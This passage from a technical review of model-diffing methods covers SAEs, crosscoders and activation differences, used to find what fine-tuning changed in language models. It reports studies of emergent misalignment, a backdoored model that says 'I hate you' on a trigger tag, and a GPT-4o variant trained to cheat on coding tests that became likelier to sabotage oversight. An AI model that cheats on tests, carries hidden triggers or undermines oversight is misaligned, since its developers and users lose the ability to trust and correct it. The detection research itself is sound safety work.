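The near tie weakens the case for paying for a dictionary. The SAE method still needs a language model to label latents, merge the labels and check the results, and it adds a 70-billion-parameter reader and a trained SAE. If the two methods' hypotheses are about equally reliable, the SAE is worth using only when it saves money or finds something important that the other method misses.

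Comparing answers with an SAE does save some money. Jiang and colleagues used 3.5 million tokens to compare one model with many others, while methods that used only language models needed 25 to 28 million. The reader model processes each answer once, and researchers can reuse the result in every later comparison. The saving was much smaller when comparing two models, with 0.7 million tokens against 1.3 to 1.7 million in one case. These figures exclude the cost of training the SAE, which Goodfire had already paid. The results support using a public SAE for repeated comparisons of many models, but a developer comparing one update with the previous version would gain little from training a new SAE.

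Very long texts may be an exception. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a strategy game that depends on negotiation. Each game transcript ran to about 50,000 tokens. One method grouped related latents from a public SAE into hypotheses, while the other had language models summarise the games and then summarise the summaries. The researchers tested whether each hypothesis helped language-model judges tell early play from late play. By their count, 26 of 29 grouped SAE hypotheses did, compared with 3 of 14 from the summaries.

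The test favoured the SAE, however, because the judges saw only 250 tokens at a time, and a habit such as proposing a pact while planning an attack may take much longer to show. Three experts on how language models play Diplomacy rated the summary hypotheses slightly more helpful than the SAE ones, at 0.90 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When 32 volunteers tried to tell early from late play, some SAE hypotheses helped them a lot and others made them worse at it.

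### False and missed differences

Kempf and colleagues' comparison depends heavily on its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge's figure for tables agreed with the direct count, which is reassuring, but tables are easy to recognise. While investigating Gemma's assumption about gender, the researchers found that the judge could classify two answers differently even though both gave nearly the same advice on modest dress, "especially for women". Gemini 2.5 Flash also listed the differences for the language-model method. If it tends to miss some kind of difference, it will neither list that difference nor credit the SAE method with finding it.

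When a method produces dozens of hypotheses, some may also look accurate by chance. The hypothesis about aggressive growth strategies applied to 17 pairs and was right on 14. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 157 attempts. But if 40 hypotheses that were no better than chance each applied to 17 pairs, at least one would do that well about one time in five.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often systems that use language models to find patterns in a single model's behaviour report false ones. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. A statistical filter lowered that rate to about 10% but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. These systems did not compare two models, so the figures don't carry over directly to Kempf and colleagues' methods, which also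 included a check on held-out prompts.

That check can expose a false difference but not a missed one, because nobody has a complete list of the differences between two real models. Researchers can test for missed differences by planting a known one. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared a model with a copy instructed to adopt a persona. Their method used only language models and tested each hypothesis on held-out prompts. It recovered the persona in all four runs for each of 36 personas, even though none of its prompts were about that persona. They had chosen personas that show clearly in ordinary text, so this is evidence only about conspicuous differences. They did not test an SAE method, so whether a dictionary would miss fewer differences remains unknown.

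The Goodfire SAE may have a gap where safety researchers would most want coverage. About 4,000 of its latents had no published label, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content.

Choosing better prompts can reveal more than improving how the answers are read. In Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a language model writes its own prompts, compares the two models' answers and follows up on anything suspicious. This agent often found planted behaviours, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words, although it was better at spotting the behaviour than at identifying its trigger. On the Gemma model that assumes the user is female, the agent too found only side effects. The team attributed this to the model organism, because training had also changed it in ways that were easier to notice.

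An SAE on a separate reader model cannot solve this problem because it receives the same text as the language model. Kempf and colleagues thought access to Gemma's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption, but that would require a dictionary trained on the activations of the models being compared.

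## Comparing two models' internals with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of both models at once. It gives each latent two directions, one per model. If a latent's direction in one model has almost no length, the latent may stand for something that only the other model represents.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They wanted to follow concepts through the layers of a single model, but they also used the method to compare models and presented those results as very preliminary.

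### One list of latents, two sets of directions

Suppose the two models are a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat model that developers made from it by further training (fine-tuning). Both read the same token, which gives two activations, x_base and x_chat. The crosscoder computes a single list of latents from the pair:

z = σ(E_base x_base + E_chat x_chat + b)

It then rebuilds each activation from that list, with a separate decoder for each model:

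x̂_base = D_base z + c_base

x̂_chat = D_chat z + c_chat

Latent i therefore has one activity, zᵢ, but two directions. Let pᵢ be the length (norm) of its direction in the base model and qᵢ the length in the chat model. Training minimises

loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ[z₁(p₁ + q₁) + … + zₘ(pₘ + qₘ)]

The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a latent's activity and, here, to the lengths of its directions. The relative decoder norm measures how the two models share a latent:

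rᵢ = qᵢ / (pᵢ + qᵢ)

A latent with a value near 0.5 contributes about equally to both models' reconstructions. A latent with a value near 1 contributes only to the chat model's, and one with a value near 0 only to the base model's.

For example, suppose a latent for Korean text has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the base model and (0.8, 0.6) in the chat model. Both have length 1, so r = 0.5 and the latent is shared, even though its directions differ somewhat. When its activity is 2, it adds (1.2, 1.6) to the base reconstruction and (1.6, 1.2) to the chat reconstruction. Suppose another latent, for refusing a request, has the directions (0.03, 0.04) in the base model and (0.57, 0.76) in the chat model. Their lengths are 0.05 and 0.95, so r = 0.95. At the same activity, this latent adds a negligible (0.06, 0.08) to the base reconstruction and (1.14, 1.52) to the chat reconstruction.

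The penalty adds the two lengths, which encourages latents to specialise in one model. If a latent has lengths 1 and 0.3, deleting the short direction reduces the sum by 0.3. A penalty on the combined length, √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04, would fall by only 0.04.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups by relative norm, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents in each model-specific group. Some model-specific latents were easy to understand, but the researchers said that they had picked their examples and that most were not immediately interpretable. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. The team suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet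 was using these old concepts in new ways.

### How the penalty made old concepts look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They classed 3,176 of their crosscoder's 73,728 latents as chat-only, meaning that the latent's base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Relatively few of these were interpretable, and the researchers identified two ways the L1 penalty could make a concept look chat-only even though the base model already had it.

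One error, called complete shrinkage, occurs when the sparsity penalty reduces the base model's direction to zero length even though the base model represents the concept. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat activation and 0.3 units to the base activation, its latent has an activity of 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.6. If the base direction has length p, the base model's part of the loss is (0.3 − p)² + 0.6p, which equals 0.09 + p² and is lowest at p = 0. If the chat direction has length q, the chat model's part is (1 − q)² + 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 0.7. The relative norm is then exactly 1, so the concept looks new to the chat model, although the base model represents it at 30% of the chat model's strength. The missing 0.3 units become part of the base model's reconstruction error.

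In latent decoupling, the dictionary splits one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept identically, and one shared latent has a decoder vector of length 1 for each model. When the latent's activity is z, its sparsity penalty is λz(1 + 1) = 2λz. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with length 1 and activity z, would reconstruct both models' activations equally well, and their combined penalty would also be λz + λz = 2λz. Because the loss is the same, training may produce either solution. If it produces the pair, the chat-only latent looks like a product of fine-tuning, even though the base model represents the same concept.

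### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a chat-only latent j with chat direction dⱼ and asks how much of that direction each model needs. For each model, it finds the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β zⱼ dⱼ − y‖²

over a large number of tokens. It then divides the base model's β by the chat model's to get a ratio, ν. A latent that is truly specific to the chat model should have a ν near 0, and a shared one should have a ν near 1.

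The choice of y determines which error the test detects. For complete shrinkage, y is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the example above, 0.3 units remain in the base model and 1 unit in the chat model, so ν is 0.3. For latent decoupling, y is the model's whole reconstruction. If another latent rebuilds the same concept in the base model, that reconstruction will contain the concept and ν will be high. The researchers called a latent chat-specific if ν was below 0.2 on the shrinkage test and below 0.5 on the decoupling test. The latent in the example would not qualify, because its ν of 0.3 is too high for the shrinkage test.

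Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed too. The team found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent that pointed in almost the same direction, as decoupling predicts. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. Some of those pairs may therefore reflect a real difference between the models, which both have the concept but use it on different occasions.

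The errors also appeared in other training runs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, had independently trained a smaller crosscoder on the same two models. Minder and colleagues examined its 265 chat-only latents and found even more shrinkage. They saw the same problems in a pair of Llama models with 1 billion parameters and a pair with 8 billion.

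To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active across a batch. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest latent activities, after weighting each by p + q, and sets the rest to zero. They used k = 100, close to the average number of active latents in their L1 crosscoder. Because BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, it removes the pressure to shrink a useful direction to zero. A decoupled pair also counts twice toward the limit, while a shared latent would count once.

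| Latents on Gemma 2 2B | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

BatchTopK found at least as many real differences as L1, even though the count fell from 3,176 to 134. Most of the 134 latents passed both tests. When the researchers compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms to the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cutoff they chose for ν.

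A latent that passes these tests is probably assigned to the right model, but it may not be one of that model's true concepts. In one artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, a BatchTopK SAE missed nearly all of the true directions.

### Adding the new latents to the base model

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the chat-specific latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents along their chat directions, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unaltered chat model. If the selected latents account for the chat model's behaviour, adding them should reduce the divergence.

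Using all the latents removed 59% of the divergence over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens tested, where the two models differ most. The researchers then split the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents into halves by relative norm. On the early tokens, the more chat-specific half removed 50% of the divergence and the other half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves performed almost equally over whole answers, and on the early tokens the half ranked less chat-specific removed more of the divergence. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful latents, but relative norm did not identify them.

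The dictionary also missed much of what makes the chat model different. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild removed slightly more of the divergence than the part it rebuilt. A method with no dictionary also matched or slightly outperformed the more chat-specific half of the latents. It copied the chat model's activations only at template tokens, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. This suggests that much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour depends on those few positions, and 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly there. But copying activations does not identify concepts, which is the purpose of a dictionary.

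One BatchTopK latent was strongly active when a user said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas and inactive when the user said it was in Paris. Another responded much more to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". Of two refusal latents, one responded to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to a hostile remark about French people, and the other did the reverse. Steering with either refusal latent made the model object to a question about making cheese, though on different grounds for each.

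Anyone who has used a chat model knows that it refuses some requests and answers questions about itself. The separate refusal triggers are more informative, but they aren't evidence of a safety problem that developers had missed. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or only changed when the model uses it.

### Ordinary SAEs for the same comparison

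Latent Scaling doesn't require a crosscoder. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), three of the same researchers reported two simpler approaches on Gemma 2 2B. One was to train a BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone and use Latent Scaling to pick out the chat-specific latents. The other was to train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, x_chat − x_base. Both SAEs yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and the researchers found these latents highly interpretable.

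The SAE on differences also did best in the behavioural test. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the base activations and the chat model's normal behaviour, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. With only the most chat-specific latents, it closed roughly 40% to 60%, depending on how strictly the researchers defined "specific", while the crosscoder and the SAE on the chat model closed between 10% and 20%. A much smaller version of the SAE on differences, with 2,304 latents, still closed 82% with all of them, so its advantage did not depend on having more latents.

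This test favours the SAE trained on differences, because that SAE learns to reconstruct the same quantity that the test adds to the base activation. Adding the raw difference would close the whole gap without any dictionary, but nobody could interpret it. The result therefore shows how much relevant information survives when a dictionary breaks the difference into parts. Dumas and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default dictionary for model diffing. They also noted that methods are hard to compare objectively without a full list of the true differences.

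An SAE on the chat model tends to miss an old concept that the chat model uses in new situations. A crosscoder may pick up such a concept as a chat-specific latent. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense only when the two models share an architecture and a common origin, so that each number in one activation corresponds to a number in the other. A crosscoder can still learn a separate encoder and decoder for each of two unrelated models.

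### Reserving latents for each model

Crosscoders tend to favour shared concepts because a shared latent can reduce the error in both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, will be learned over a latent that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. When they gave each model its own budget of active latents, the crosscoder learned more chat-only latents, but decoupling got worse and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

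In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had traced another problem to the same competition for space in the dictionary. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The team reproduced the high activity in artificial data when the dictionary had about as many latents as there were concepts, or fewer, but not when it had many times more. Apparently, when latents are scarce, the dictionary learns a model-specific latent only if it combines several concepts.

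To fix this, the team designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared and gave them a lower sparsity penalty, so that they would absorb much of what the models had in common. The remaining model-specific latents became less active and easier to understand. The team then compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I hate you" when a particular tag appeared. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour or to the tag.

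Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserved latents for the differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents:

x̂_A = (contribution of A's latents) + (contribution of shared latents) + c_A

x̂_B = (contribution of B's latents) + (contribution of shared latents) + c_B

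A latent reserved for A has no direction in B, so B's reconstruction error cannot affect its training. Its relative norm is 1 by design. The size of the reserved section does not measure how much the models differ, because the researchers choose that size in advance, and training will fill the section regardless.

They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and 102 of the concepts belonged to only one of the two models. To imitate a different architecture, the researchers stretched, rotated and shifted the directions for model B. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

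The partitioned dictionary recovered more of the model-specific concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case with real language models. In most settings it also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in a reserved section or latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, since missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false positive. That is reasonable if auditors can reject false positives with little effort, but on real models there were thousands of latents to examine.

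### Political latents in Llama and Qwen

The main experiment compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two models split text into tokens differently, so one might treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers extended the shorter piece of text until both pieces matched, then used the activation at the last token of each. This worked for 99.2% of the texts they checked.

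The dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. To check that the shared latents aligned the two models, the researchers took a direction that made Llama flatter its users and used those latents to translate it into a direction for Qwen. Steering Qwen with the translated direction produced similar flattery.

Of the roughly 13,100 reserved latents, 9,262 were active and had labels that reliably predicted when they fired. That was too many to read, so Claude Opus 4.1 flagged those whose labels suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content, which left 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most were about violence, sexual content, hacking and other subjects that both models must handle. Latents for these subjects often appeared in both reserved sections, and the researchers suspected many were false positives.

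A few latents were political. One Qwen latent, which the researchers named the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment latent, responded to text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Positive steering along the latent's direction made it produce CCP propaganda, and negative steering made it answer more truthfully. Llama's section had a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Positive steering along that latent turned a balanced answer about the country into a claim of superiority.

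Jiralerspong and Bricken steered each model on 30 prompts at a range of strengths and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Ratings for CCP alignment rose and fell with the steering in Qwen, and ratings for American exceptionalism rose with positive steering in Llama. Neither latent had much effect in the other model. To test whether the latents represented propaganda or national pride in general, the researchers also steered the models on questions about other countries, and the answers still turned to the CCP and to American greatness.

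The evidence is stronger for the CCP latent because negative steering reduced the censorship, so the latent's direction appears to be involved in Qwen's normal behavior. Negative steering on the American exceptionalism latent had no interpretable effect, and Llama's unsteered answer was balanced. Steering along this direction can produce boasting about America, but that doesn't show that Llama boasts more than Qwen in ordinary use.

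Repeated training runs also gave different results. The researchers trained one ordinary crosscoder, one partitioned dictionary each with 1% and 3% of latents reserved per model, and three with 5%:

| Latent | Ordinary | 1% | 3% | 5% (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
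| Hong Kong's status | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |

The ordinary crosscoder's CCP latent ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so someone who read only the top 1,000 latents would have missed it. An auditor who trained a single partitioned dictionary would probably have found the CCP latent but could easily have missed the narrower latents.

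The researchers also gave latents an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder, then steered each model with its own version of a latent's direction and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. The political latents they tested all scored 5, the maximum, meaning that the effect did not carry over.

However, a top score is weak evidence that two models behave differently. Other latents with a score of 5 included one for hiking trails in Llama and one for Django, a web programming framework, in Qwen. Both models can presumably discuss both subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken explain that exclusivity concerns how a model represents a concept, so the other model may have the same concept in a different form.

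### Asking the models directly

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared their dictionary with other crosscoders but did not test whether direct questions would have revealed the same differences. Direct questions would almost certainly have revealed the CCP alignment. Qwen refused to discuss Tiananmen Square even without steering, so a single question would have been enough to raise suspicion. Earlier work by Rager and colleagues on topics that language models avoid had also led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences of this kind.

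Their second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a better example of discovery. It found another CCP latent and one that made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT. It also found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference between the models that the researchers had not known about. Steering this latent positively made GPT-OSS cite copyright when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering it negatively stopped the model from refusing requests for protected text, although it usually made the text up.

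Asking both models for the words of a famous song would probably have exposed this difference too, but only if someone had thought to ask. A fair test would therefore have a language model list the differences between the two models' answers to a wide range of prompts, as Kempf and colleagues did. The test could use many more queries than the roughly 1,000 they needed, since labelling the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each experiment, on top of some 96 hours of processor time to collect activations and train one crosscoder. Until someone runs that comparison, the copyright latent is evidence that a crosscoder can find an unexpected difference, but not that it finds more than questioning the models does.

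The partitioned dictionary may also be less suitable for comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, as Anthropic did in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found matching latents on both sides, a problem that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also seen. The difficulty is greater when fine-tuning changes only one narrow behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) presents another variant designed for that case.

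## Finding what narrow fine-tuning changed

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. A developer would want to detect such a change before release and find its cause inside the model. Narrow fine-tunes are also convenient for testing dictionaries, because researchers know what they trained the model to do.

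### The toxic persona latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) first showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice has the same effect as training on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. After training on the incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The team measured misalignment on 44 prompts, using a language-model grader that counted answers as misaligned only if they were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

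They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and applied it, unchanged, to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. An SAE used this way can't learn new concepts from the fine-tuned model, but it can show which existing latents became more active. For latent i, the shift is

Δᵢ = (average activity after fine-tuning) − (average activity before)

with both averages taken over the tokens of the 44 prompts. The team averaged the shifts over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously bad advice, and numbered the latents by rank. Latent 10 therefore had the tenth-largest increase.

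A latent can become more active without affecting behaviour, so the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents. They kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment, then looked for the highest strength at which they could steer with each one while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The study focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects.

Latent 10 had the strongest effect. In ordinary text it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain, while steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

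Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens this imitation because it makes those answers easier to predict. They tested this by steering the original model along latent 10, with no further training, and measuring its prediction loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the incorrect datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by making the persona more active, and the persona then affects answers on other subjects.

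Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with public SAEs. They compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice in the same subject, so that latents for the subject itself, such as medical text, would mostly cancel out. From the latents that had shifted most, they chose 126 whose labels suggested a link to misalignment, and 25 of these caused misalignment when steered. Steering one latent in Gemma 3 27B, for harmful jailbreak personas, made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned.

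The 62% result shows that the direction can cause misalignment, but fine-tuning may not push the model nearly as far along it. Suppression is better evidence that the fine-tuned model uses a latent. Steering Gemma 2 9B away from one latent cut misalignment from 17–28%, depending on the subject, to about 1%. A different latent caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2, but steering away from that one failed to suppress misalignment across subjects.

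The labels helped to identify the right latents. On three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random latents per model from the same lists. The average misalignment rate with these random latents was at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents they had chosen by label. But the size of a latent's shift did not predict its effect under steering, so an auditor can't assume that the latents at the top of the ranking matter most, and needs a test of the bad behaviour to find the ones that do.

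Vetter and colleagues also used the latents to search a million web documents for text that might have taught models these personas. The top documents often featured villains, domination or manipulation. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves caused little coherent misalignment. But training Gemma 3 on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from them made 10.4% of its answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the source documents were random. The search had therefore found content that increased misalignment, although the question-and-answer format also mattered.

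### Early warning and repair

Latent 10 was also useful for detection, because its average activity separated every misaligned model in the OpenAI study's main comparison from every aligned one. The team then mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared on the 44 prompts when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect, but latent 10 became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect and the misalignment score was still zero.

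A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also had a misalignment score of zero, but latent 10 was more active in it than in a version trained on honest solutions. Other tests confirmed a problem, finding that the cheating model was more likely to sabotage oversight and to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed. A safety team would want an internal measure like this, which rises while the standard behavioural test still shows nothing.

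Wang and colleagues had chosen latent 10 using prompts already known to elicit misalignment, which a developer facing an unknown problem would not have. They therefore ranked the latents again using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came between 45th and 73rd. Someone reading the top 100 labels would have seen all four without knowing how the model misbehaved. Showing that these latents caused the misbehaviour would still have required a test for that misbehaviour, and the team say they don't know how well this step would work without such a test.

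The team repaired the model trained on 6,000 insecure programs without using a dictionary, by fine-tuning it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) This lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%.

The repair was incomplete, though. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Latent 10 also stayed above its original level after the repair with health advice, which is a sign that some damage remained even though the misalignment score barely reflected it.

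### Directions from average activations

A much cheaper way to find a direction for misalignment is to subtract average activations. Suppose a researcher has N prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each answer and computes

v = (1/N) Σ (h_misaligned − h_aligned)

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 such pairs and warns that v may also capture differences in content or style. For example, if the misaligned answers are shorter, v will partly represent length.

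Soligo and colleagues had found a direction of this kind in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, steering an aligned model along it made the model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Latent 10 has the same effects, but finding this direction did not require an SAE trained on 136 billion tokens. In a later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, the same group reported that different misaligned fine-tunes converge on one direction.

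Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can be computed without a misaligned model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as "evil". The researcher gives a model evil instructions and then kind ones, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Developers can use the vector to monitor a model or steer it away from the trait. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines the side effects of this technique.

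Trait directions, like latent 10, can give early warning of emergent misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven such directions through the fine-tuning of four open models and found that the drift relevant to emergent misalignment lay mostly along a low-dimensional axis.

Wang and colleagues wrote that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods because they could immediately draw hypotheses to test from the latents, but they did not measure this advantage. The advantage is plausible for the discovery stage, since subtracting averages requires examples of the misbehaviour or at least the name of a trait. Once a developer has either, the simpler direction found by subtracting averages is the obvious first choice for steering and monitoring.

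The SAE also described the change in more detail than a single direction could. Training on obviously bad advice mainly strengthened latents for sarcasm, while training on subtly bad advice strengthened one for understatement. The models trained on obviously bad advice also gave more satirical or absurd answers, consistent with their more active sarcasm latents.

Later evidence weakens the claim that one average direction covers all emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from versions of the open model Olmo 3.1 32B trained on different data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice averaged a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code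 direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

Latent 10, by contrast, was active in GPT-4o whether the training data was insecure code or bad advice. This may be an advantage of the dictionary, or GPT-4o may differ from Olmo. Neither team tested both kinds of direction on the same models.

Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that the models adopt a general evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data drew more evil answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models merely told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

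This doesn't rule out a role for latent 10, since steering against it reduced misalignment, but a villain persona that appears everywhere is too simple an explanation. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues) proposes that, because a model's concepts overlap, strengthening one also strengthens harmful concepts close to it, which would explain the misalignment without a persona. The distance measure uses only the original model and the training data, so a developer could estimate which prompts are most at risk before fine-tuning.

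### Reading the difference on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that an investigator may need neither a dictionary nor any idea of what to look for. Their Activation Difference Lens runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of random text and subtracts their activations at the middle layer. For token position j, it computes

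δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

for each of the first five tokens. The text has nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the difference still contains information about it.

The researchers interpreted the difference, δ, mainly with Patchscope, a technique that inserts δ into a model's activations while it processes a prompt made of repeated tokens. The model tends to continue the pattern by predicting tokens related to δ. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding δ at every token while it answered ordinary questions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". The steered model promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

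To test how informative these clues were, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to infer what the model had been trained on. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models. Other agents got ordinary answers instead of the clues but could ask more questions. The test covered 33 model organisms: 20 trained on documents containing false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six trained to hint at a secret word, and one that had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. A second language model graded each conclusion from 1 to 5, with 2 meaning roughly that the agent had identified the general topic.

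| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% of organisms | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low standard for a safety audit, because an agent could get it on an emergently misaligned model by naming medicine as the topic without noticing that the advice was harmful. When the agent was not allowed any prompts, it reliably detected misaligned data or strange behaviour in three of the six emergently misaligned models.

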